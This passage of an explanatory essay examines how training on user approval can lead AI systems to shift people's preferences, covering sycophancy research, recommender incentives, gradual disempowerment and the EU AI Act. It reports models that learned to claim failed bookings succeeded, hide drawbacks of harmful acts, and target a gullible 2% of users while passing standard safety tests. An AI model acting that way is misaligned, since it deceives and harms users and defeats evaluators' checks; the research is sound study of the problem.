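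In one setting, a simulated user asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In another setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In two other settings, which rewarded agreement, the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use and to endorse extreme political views.

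At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers then reduced the share who rewarded it to 2% in the setting where people talk about their problems as if to a therapist. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving the other 98% suitable advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest score, because encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the 98%. The descriptions of the 2% included hints that they were gullible, but the result held without those hints.

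Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and talked more users out of booking instead.

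These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers chose what those users rewarded. The experiments therefore show what such training can produce if some users reward harmful behavior, but they don't estimate how many real users do. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit individually than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer.

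OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users when it released a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but OpenAI released it because users in a comparison trial liked it. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured users' approval. Anthropic's users likewise gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgment.

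### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this is right. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

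The effect of preference training on how often a model agrees with users' false beliefs depends on which answers earn more reward and how often the model agreed before training. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees 30% of the time before training. If agreeing answers earn one point more than corrections and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and the model then agrees 54% of the time. If corrections earn one point more, agreement falls to 14%. If the model agreed only 1% of the time before training, the same one-point reward for agreement raises this to only 2.7%.

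Shapira and colleagues then examined public reward models, which are trained to predict people's ratings. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts that contained a user's mistake, the reward models scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Having a model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made its answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

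*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. It measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example questions and answers, and after that stage the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Over all nine, the average change was about 0.3 points. If the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, the two effects could largely cancel out, which would help explain the small average change.

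Preference training may still have contributed. In all three models' preference data, the answers raters preferred were on average closer to the models' internal pattern for sycophancy than the answers they rejected. Other AI models that had themselves been through preference training also wrote many of the examples in the earlier stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

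Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, find that two kinds of sycophancy begin at different stages of training. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of small open models. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, already moved towards an answer if the question mentioned that someone believed it, and moved further if that person was a professor than if the source was unreliable. When someone simply objected after they had answered, base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training changed its answers more often. If the objection named another answer, most of these later versions abandoned answers they had been confident in about as often as answers they had been unsure of, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

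In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, base models often abandoned correct answers under pressure. The simulated users in that test went on to give reasons and citations, and the base models wrote free-form answers that were sometimes malformed. Yao and colleagues used a plain objection and determined the model's choice from the probability it gave each answer letter. These differences in method could explain much of the disagreement between the results.

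Yao and colleagues also distinguish between the effect of a user's claim on a model and the model's initial confidence in its answer. Suppose the right answer leads a wrong one by 3 in log-odds, and a user's claim reduces that lead by 2. The model keeps its answer, but if the lead had been only 1, the same claim would have changed it. A company could therefore reduce the number of changed answers just by making its model more confident, without reducing the effect of users' claims.

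A developer who corrects only the ratings will leave in place any sycophancy the model learned from ordinary text and example answers. Eliminating sycophancy also doesn't eliminate every incentive to influence users. A sycophantic model adapts to what its user already thinks, while Helen's app gains by changing what she likes.

### Training on users who cannot change

A developer could test for an influence incentive by training the same system twice on simulated users, once with tastes that respond to what the users see and once with tastes that stay fixed. Pushing pop to Helen earns 68 points if her taste can change but only 12 if it can't. If the system pushes pop only in the first run, it does so because her taste can change. If it pushes pop in both runs, there is another cause, perhaps a poor estimate of what she likes.

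The test's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated users are. In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on records of what a system had shown people and what they chose. It predicted changes in taste almost as well as a method that was given the true rules. But it overrated the most manipulative recommender, estimating its score by users' original tastes at 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. The model still ranked the recommenders in the right order, so a developer can trust such a model more for comparing two designs than for declaring one safe.

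Developers could check assistants with less work by adapting Shapira and colleagues' method. They would write pairs of answers to the same question, one that leaves the decision to the user and one that pushes the user towards a particular choice, and see which the reward model scores higher. After training, reviewers should read conversations with particular groups of users as well as a general sample, because a model that targets 2% of users will look normal in most conversations.

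### What the remedies cost

Training on short-term results would solve Helen's problem, since pushing pop increases the reward only from the fifth month. But a system trained this way would learn little about anything whose benefits come slowly, such as teaching a difficult subject. Short-term training also rewards some kinds of harmful influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a system can learn to avoid it only if its training includes those later effects. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

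Feedback collected months later has the opposite problem. It would catch clickbait and a message that Daniel regrets by December. But six months after the app starts pushing pop, Helen will say she likes the recommendations. A developer could count late regret against the system and give no credit for late approval. This would weaken the incentive without removing it, because changing Helen's taste also prevents her regret. There is little evidence on how language models behave when trained on long-term rewards. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than they saw with one or two steps.

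Another remedy is to penalise changes in taste. In the recommender study, Carroll and colleagues added up three scores for each recommendation: by the user's current taste, by their taste at the start, and by the taste they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. With only the first two, Helen's jazz path gets 100 points and the pop path 80. In the simulation, using all three scores cut the long-term recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, and raised its score by users' original tastes from −0.08 to 6.21. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The penalty also applies to good changes. If the app introduced Helen to opera and she loved it, her enjoyment would count for less because she hadn't liked opera at the start.

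Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the example above, the right amount is one point, which keeps agreement at 30% instead of letting it rise to 54%, but doesn't correct the model's existing tendency to agree. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this penalty in full training, though earlier work found that a similar one reduces sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a model agrees by choosing what to mention. Someone must also establish that the user's belief is false, so the penalty can't be applied to questions such as whether a parking charge is fair.

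Shapira and colleagues also suspect that people are more likely to reward agreement when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may believe the mistake in the question. They haven't tested this, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do come from people rating answers to their own questions. If they are right, having someone else rate the answers would reduce the bias, but it would cost more and the rater would know less about what the user needed.

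### Limits on how a person may change

Kanwal and Tran's framework, Constructive Alignment, sets limits in place of a single score. A system may try to improve a person's well-being, but only along paths that stay within those limits. The first limit concerns conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values:

J_coh(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

Here τ is the path from time 0 to time T, and D_coh measures how much these layers disagree at time t in the situation sₜ. γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 gives later conflict less weight. ε_coh is the most conflict allowed. Suppose that, at four in the morning, Ruth's momentary wants would lead her to open her assistant 90% of the time, while her commitment to her friends would lead her to do so 30% of the time. If D_coh is the difference between these two probabilities, it is 0.6 each night, which adds up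 to 4.2 over a week when γ is 1.

The second limit concerns endorsement:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole path, judged by the preferences θ_T that they have at the end.

Ruth could satisfy both limits by no longer caring about her friends. Her wants and commitments would then agree, reducing D_coh to zero, and she would look back on the year with approval. The framework therefore depends heavily on a third limit, which caps how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline. If the baseline is the preferences of similar nurses who have no assistant, this limit could catch Ruth's change. But Kanwal and Tran define the distance between average preferences, so a system that was equally likely to make Ruth much more or much less sociable could appear to have no effect.

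A fourth limit is that a system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. The paper doesn't specify how to measure the layers and distances, which baseline to use or how strict the limits should be, and it reports no experiments. Developers can't yet train a system on these formulas, but they could use them as a list of things to measure in long-term studies. Kanwal and Tran suggest stricter requirements for persistent, personalised systems.

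They also separate what a system learns to do from how its designers present it to people. This matters because a company can change the design without retraining the system. If Ruth's assistant messages her every night at the hour when she is loneliest, the company can switch off the message.

### Answers and rules that leave room for the user

A developer can also change the form of the answers. When Joan asks about the parking charge, the assistant could give the strongest reasons on each side, including the one about the hospital staff. Someone still has to decide which views to include. Giving two sides equal space can mislead when a question has an established answer, as it would if Martin's assistant treated whether the moon landings happened as an open question.

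The assistant could instead ask Joan for her own view first. This might help her to think for herself, since people who write with AI suggestions often react to them instead of working out their own position. But Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the model's answer will probably shift towards Joan's view once that view is in the prompt. The developer could avoid this by having the model draft its answer before it receives her view. Some users will find the extra question annoying and give a thumbs down, so a reward based on approval could train the model to stop asking it.

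The same difficulty applies to written principles. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training and to strengthen honesty and transparency, which it called principles in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Honesty alone wouldn't protect Helen, because the app can change her taste without telling her anything false. A principle of user autonomy would also have to cover that kind of influence. To test whether such a principle has any effect, an assessor can check which training score falls when the model breaks it. If no score falls and users' approval rises, training will reward the model for breaking the principle.

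### The charge of paternalism

Critics can object that all these remedies let a company decide what people may come to want. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who, for the sake of her health, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later asks it to order fast food, it must either overrule her current request or ignore the instruction she gave for this situation.

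The objection is weak against removing a reward for changing people. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change someone's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. Without the reward, the app can still play pop if Helen hears some at a friend's house and asks for more. Leaving the reward in place would not be neutral either, because the company chose a score that is higher if Helen likes pop. Kanwal and Tran consider it implausible to prevent all influence, so a company has to decide which influence to reward.

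Penalties that refer to a person's original tastes are more open to the charge of paternalism. They would make the app slow to recommend pop to Helen even if she came to like it on her own. The charge is strongest when a system tries to correct what someone wants. Kanwal and Tran name addiction, discrimination and violence as cases that may need such correction. Discrimination and violence hurt other people, so preventing them isn't paternalism in the usual sense. Addiction is the harder case, although many addicted people ask for help.

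Asking users which kinds of influence they want would answer part of the objection. Someone learning Spanish wants her assistant to change her, and Helen might choose a setting that introduces her to new music every week. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such wishes. Most users will probably keep the default settings, so the company's choice of default will still matter. Alice could decide in advance how to cancel her rule, for instance by giving the assistant a day's notice. If she still wanted fast food the next day, the assistant would order it.

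## Judging whether the changes could become permanent

Alice can cancel her rule about fast food with a day's notice. But for a society to reverse a change it regrets, people have to notice the problem, argue about it and persuade others to change course. The harm a bad change does therefore depends heavily on whether people are still able to do these things.

Suppose a change does 10 points of harm to well-being in Joan's town each year, and each year there is a 20% chance that residents notice and reverse it. On average, it will last five years and do 50 points of harm. If the change also makes people worse at noticing, so that the yearly chance falls to 1%, it will last 100 years on average and do 1,000 points of harm, even though the yearly harm is the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence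 over their civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it.

### Fixing values too early

Some philosophers worry about permanence even when the values look good today. An 18th-century empire that could make its values permanent might well have made slavery permanent. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), uses "value lock-in" for an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. One of his examples is the Han dynasty's adoption of Confucianism, which shaped Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years.

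*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists ways AI could help a group do this on purpose. A regime could build AI supporters that never waver, whereas human supporters might. It could also use new technology to shape the preferences of later generations.

Lock-in could also happen by accident, through assistants that faithfully serve people's current values. *Position* (2026) cites research showing that values can long outlast the events that produced them, and argues that AI aligned to current preferences would strengthen whatever values a society already has, including favouritism towards one's own group.

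*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models how much an assistant could slow people down. Circumstances change at a steady rate, a user gradually adapts her values to them, and her assistant pulls her back towards its record of what she used to value. In the long run her values trail behind by

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast its record updates, and w is how fast she learns from her surroundings. With the paper's defaults (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), she is 40 steps behind. She would be 20 steps behind without the assistant's pull, and 24 if its record updated five times as fast.

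These figures describe a delay rather than lock-in. In one simulation, a population with strongly aligned assistants was still badly adapted 120 steps after a sudden shock, when the run ended. But the equations for a single user imply that recovery continues slowly as long as w is above zero, so the change would be permanent only if people stopped learning from experience. The model assumes that circumstances determine which values are best, which few moral philosophers would accept.

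### The argument about culture

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Their argument about culture has four premises:

1. AI systems take over much of the making of stories, news, images and arguments.
2. They also take over much of the work of choosing, spreading and discussing these things.
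3. Culture then comes under less pressure to serve people. Ideas that ruined their followers used to die out, because a culture needed healthy, productive people to carry it. AI systems could keep such ideas going.
4. Economic and political changes reinforce the shift. People whose labour nobody needs have less money and less political leverage, and a culture that approves of handing decisions to AI speeds up both losses.

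There is good evidence that AI now makes a large share of cultural products. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages and, after correcting for AI detectors' errors, estimated that about 24% of the pages a public web crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

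People probably read less AI text than these figures suggest, because it is more common on obscure sites. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of hair salons and dog walkers, and 11.6% on the most connected, such as the Internet Archive. But newspapers publish AI text too. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a detector found signs of AI writing in 9.1% of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025.

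It is reasonable to count edited text alongside generated text because an edit can change an argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021 and had models from three companies revise them. All three moved the essays' meaning in the same direction, while the students' own revisions changed it less and in various directions. One student had written that the benefits of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model told to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

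The evidence that AI systems choose differently from people is more mixed. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. The models picked GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), earlier studies found that some search systems also favour AI-written passages over human-written ones with the same meaning.

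The preference disappeared for literary writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time when neither version had an author label. When the researchers falsely labelled the AI version as human-written, models chose it 64.1% of the time and people 61.5%. Honest labels might therefore help human work compete, but few publishers provide them. Researchers read 200 flagged newspaper articles and found that only 7 disclosed the use of AI.

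The claim that selection for human interests will weaken is still a forecast. The closest evidence comes from peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers. An outside analysis classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave less weight than human reviews to clarity and significance and more to reproducibility, and scored papers a point higher on average. So an institution's criteria can shift without anyone proposing the change. But more attention to reproducibility could be good for science, and no study has yet found a culture that serves people worse because AI systems carry it.

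The claim that culture, the economy and the state will reinforce one another is also a forecast. *Who's in Charge?* sketches one way this could happen. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and express values that those people would not, a growing share of important work will reflect those values.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes the economic part of the argument. He argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the capital and can have AI invest it for them. He expects power to end up with a small group of owners and officials, and thinks it much less likely that everyone will lose it. The two outcomes might feel much the same to most residents of Joan's town, but they call for different remedies.

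### Four routes to permanence

Even if all four premises hold, people might still reverse the change. At least four developments could prevent them.

The first route is the loss of a comparison group. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt that behaviour free of AI's influence still exists, and the spread of AI text makes their doubt more plausible. Without a comparison group, people may find it hard to see that anything has changed. On its own, this makes correction slower but not impossible, because some questions are less affected than others. Researchers can still compare versions of an assistant by randomly assigning people to them, and they can read what people wrote before 2022. Visokay and colleagues used pages from those years to estimate how often their detectors raise false alarms. An archive preserves the old arguments, but it can't show what people today would have thought without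 AI.

A change could also last because new generations never practise the older habits. If Ruth's friendships lapse, she still remembers what they were like, but a child who has always taken quarrels to an assistant has no earlier habit to return to. There is barely any evidence on this, since a child born when ChatGPT came out has only just turned four. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a study in which children grew attached within days to a robot in their home that couldn't speak, and turned to it for comfort when separated from their mothers. He notes that there is no conclusive evidence that such attachments replace relationships with people in the long term.

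Even lost habits can come back. Hebrew had no native speakers for well over a thousand years, until enthusiasts in the late 19th century began raising children in it. They had books, communities that still prayed in the language, and a strong reason to speak it. An ability such as arguing with a neighbour while staying on good terms leaves fewer records than a language, so its survival depends more on a minority who keep practising it.

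A few providers could also set the defaults for everyone. Jedlička compares early choices about AI with Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled the width of railway track. But AI defaults can be easier to change than track, which is expensive to relay. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. Defaults are more likely to last if nobody objects to them, or if later models inherit them through training data.

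Competition among providers protects people only if their products differ. Żatuchin found no sign that models prefer their own text to that of other models, and could rule out all but a small preference. The models have similar preferences, so a text that one company's model prefers will probably be preferred by its rivals' models too. The three companies' models that edited the student essays also all changed them in the same direction. Models differ more on contested political subjects. Jedlička points to differences between American and Chinese models, and to Grok, which its owner promotes as "anti-woke".

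The most serious possibility is that the institutions that should respond to these changes depend on the AI systems causing them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that governments that buy AI models also take on norms that developers built into them, and that AI can weaken the bodies that oversee it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to its many parts failing for different reasons. If a newspaper, a court and a university all rely on one assistant for their research, they may all miss the same mistake.

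Kulveit argues in the essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that people who study the economy expect the state to correct it, while others expect culture to correct the state, or economic power to shape culture. Each expectation is reasonable by itself, but all of these systems may be coming to rely less on people at the same time. This dependence on AI deserves the most attention because it would also disable the remedies for the other three. So far, the evidence shows that newsrooms and peer reviewers use AI widely, which is well short of being unable to work without it.

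### Earlier media and failed predictions

People have often predicted that a new medium would ruin the judgement of those who grew up with it. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on film and radio. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and a historian later found that he had altered his evidence. Those generations grew up without the damage he and Preston feared. Sceptics reasonably ask why predictions about AI should be more accurate.

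But failed predictions of ruin don't show that earlier media had no effect. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found that Brazilian women had fewer children in areas that received a network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. Nobody had argued with these women, and an experiment that measured opinions after one episode would probably have found no effect. Good or bad, the change concerned one of the most important decisions in a person's life.

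Printing had larger effects. Jedlička describes it as a condition for the spread of the Reformation and plausibly a contributor to the wars that followed. Europe changed course many times afterwards, often with the help of printed books. So the record of earlier media gives some reason to expect both deep change and eventual correction. That record is a weaker guide to AI, though, because people wrote every pamphlet and episode.

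### Reasons to expect resistance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. They check what they hear against what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker, and most propaganda and advertising fails to persuade them. Field evidence supports him on elections. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

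This is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot can persuade a whole population of anything. It is less relevant to influence that people don't recognise as persuasion, such as a writing assistant's suggestions. Checking claims against existing beliefs also protects adults better than children, who are still forming theirs. Trust in machines varies too. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and other research in which they followed advice more closely because they thought it came from an algorithm.

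Jedlička mainly criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes things worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the decline. People who feel that something threatens their freedom tend to resist and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a uniform global outcome less likely.

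Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, gives a reason to expect less resistance to cultural change. People notice when they lose a job, but a change in what they want doesn't feel like a loss. Most of the protests that Jedlička lists concern jobs, surveillance or physical danger, so they don't refute Sahoo's point. Resistance can also fail, as the textile workers' did, and Jedlička himself warns that suppressing a revolt can entrench the existing order for decades.

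Davidson adds that people still pay for culture, so they can demand what is good for them. He suggests that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who flourish. This should help against a compulsion that makes someone lose her job within a year, but it should help less in Ruth's case, because she looks content and says she is. Sahoo's point also applies, because culture helps shape the demand that is supposed to constrain it.

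Davidson also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond, with AI's help. But that time is useful only if people still want to hear about the problem, and in the most convincing version of the threat he could construct, they treat warnings as attacks on their status and come to prefer assistants that play down the danger.

### AI that helps people deliberate

AI could also strengthen the means of correction. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine in studies with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question. The system drafts several statements for the group, predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticise that statement, and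 the system revises it.

Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Agreement alone would be a doubtful benefit, since a mediator can produce it by leaving out awkward points. Encouragingly, the successful statements included dissenters' objections while respecting the majority's position. In Joan's town, such a statement might have kept the hospital staff in the discussion.

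The effects also depend on design. AI message suggestions reduced political sorting only when they took account of other members' views. All of these effects were observed in short sessions. If every council in a country used the same AI mediator, its standard for a fair summary could become a default that few people question, so councils would do well to use several mediators and publish the original opinions beside the summary.

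### Signs that would raise or lower concern

| What to watch | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison groups | The AI share on the most connected websites catches up with the rest | Some communities and publications continue without AI and let researchers study them |
| New generations | Young adults argue and judge evidence worse than earlier cohorts did at the same age, and practice doesn't help | A few weeks of practice closes the gap |
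| Defaults | Rival models' answers to contested questions become more alike | Models differ, and people switch between them |
| Responding institutions | Courts, newspapers and regulators can't do their main work during an AI outage | They find faults in AI systems and get them fixed |
| Speed of correction | Known errors survive longer in public opinion after a correction | Known errors fade faster |

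The most direct sign is how quickly people correct false beliefs, because they would lose that ability if the changes became permanent. Researchers could choose widely reported errors from before and after 2022, matched by subject and prominence, and track how long people kept believing each one. Correction could also slow for other reasons, such as falling trust in newspapers, so a difference between heavy and light users of AI would be more informative than the overall trend.

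Sahoo proposes a four-part index of human influence over culture. It measures how much of widely consumed culture people make, how much of its distribution they decide, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. A weighted sum of the four can hide a serious loss in one. If the parts have equal weight and stand at 70, 60, 80 and 50, the index is 65. It would still be 65 if human interaction fell from 80 to 40 while the others rose to 80, 70 and 70.

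Sahoo also proposes that regulators step in when any part falls by more than a set amount within 12 months. With a threshold of 5 points, a part that fell by 4 points every year would never trigger a review, although it would lose 40 points in a decade. Comparing each year with a fixed starting point, such as 2022, would catch the decline in its second year.

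## What existing law covers

Sahoo's trigger for regulators is only a proposal. Whether existing laws apply depends on other facts, such as the use of a deceptive technique, an injury to a particular person or the number of people who use a service. Joan's town lets us test whether these laws also cover a slow change in what people consider.

Suppose the town is in the European Union and most residents have used the same assistant for two years. Its answers about transport are lawful and accurate, but they nearly always discuss congestion and revenue and seldom mention who will have to pay. Nobody at the company planned this pattern, which came from training on answers that users rated highly. Over the two years, residents stop asking who pays, and the council adopts a parking charge with no exemption for the hospital's night staff.

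### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI, and has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
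- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Joan's assistant is on the market, so the dispute would be about technique, distortion and harm.

The Commission reads "technique" broadly. One of its examples of a subliminal technique is misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice the rest. It also accepts that a system can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, because training on human feedback can reward manipulation. Williams and colleagues' model learned to mislead simulated users in this way. A regulator in Joan's case would therefore want a test showing that answers earn more reward in training when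 they leave out the night staff. The company could reply that the omission is "merely incidental", which the Commission excludes from the ban on manipulative techniques if the provider took suitable precautions.

Distortion is easier to argue than one might expect. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the options and their risks and benefits, and an impairment can affect how people form opinions and beliefs. The regulator doesn't have to show that anyone's behaviour has already changed, only that the system is likely to change the behaviour of an average member of the group. The guidelines also draw on consumer law, under which the EU's Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. But the effect must be substantial, and lawful persuasion doesn't count. In experiments, ordinary assistants have mostly had small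 effects on opinions, which a regulator would struggle to call an appreciable impairment.

Harm is the biggest obstacle. The main types that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Wider harm to society can add to these, and the guidelines take account of cumulative effects, the number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible. But the harm to each person must still be significant in itself, and Joan has lost only a consideration she might have weighed.

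The night staff have a better claim, because the ban also covers harm to people who never used the system. At €5 a day for 220 days, the charge costs a nurse €1,100 a year. But the case would probably fail on causation. The council imposed the charge, so the regulator would need a plausible causal link from the assistant's omissions to residents' opinions, and from those opinions to the council's vote.

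Ruth's case is closer to the ban. The Commission notes that psychological harm can build up unnoticed, and gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it. Article 5(1)(b), a separate ban, covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but exploiting loneliness can fall under Article 5(1)(a). If Ruth's assistant times its messages for her loneliest hours, a regulator could reasonably call that a manipulative technique. The regulator would still have to prove significant harm, and the Commission's example involves suicidal behaviour and risks to other people, which are far more serious than lapsed friendships. Providers aren't responsible for changes caused by outside events they could not foresee, so the regulator would have to separate the assistant's effect from that of Ruth's night shifts, as an assessor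 would.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so high.

The Institute for European Policymaking's *Europe’s AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* argues for a ban that applies when people lose autonomous decision-making, whatever technology causes the loss. Such a ban would help in Joan's case only if it also dropped the requirement of significant harm.

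### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to delay most duties for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The high-risk category includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but not general assistants that influence votes without being intended to. The delay therefore matters more for campaign software than for Joan's assistant. The manipulation ban and the duties for general-purpose models still apply (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026).

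The amendments also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks these rules if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. An inspector can test for this by trying to make the system produce a forbidden image. A similar test wouldn't work for Joan's assistant, because each of its answers about parking would pass inspection.

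### Labels and the code for large models

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. Publishers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Generative systems must mark their output so that software can detect it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, and breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

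Joan knows she is talking to an AI, so her assistant can comply fully without mentioning the night staff. Labels also do little to make a message less persuasive.

The AI Act places further duties on companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies must assess and reduce such risks, and they can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires companies that sign it to assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which it describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs".

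The word "strategic" makes it doubtful that an unplanned habit counts. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) criticises the definition as too abstract and wants it to name specific threats to elections, such as AI calls that discourage people from voting. Such a list would give companies clearer instructions but could make it even easier to overlook an assistant that leaves things out. Joan's case fits better under the code's broader references to risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But the company would have to identify the risk itself, and it has little reason to look for one that its users don't complain about.

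### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

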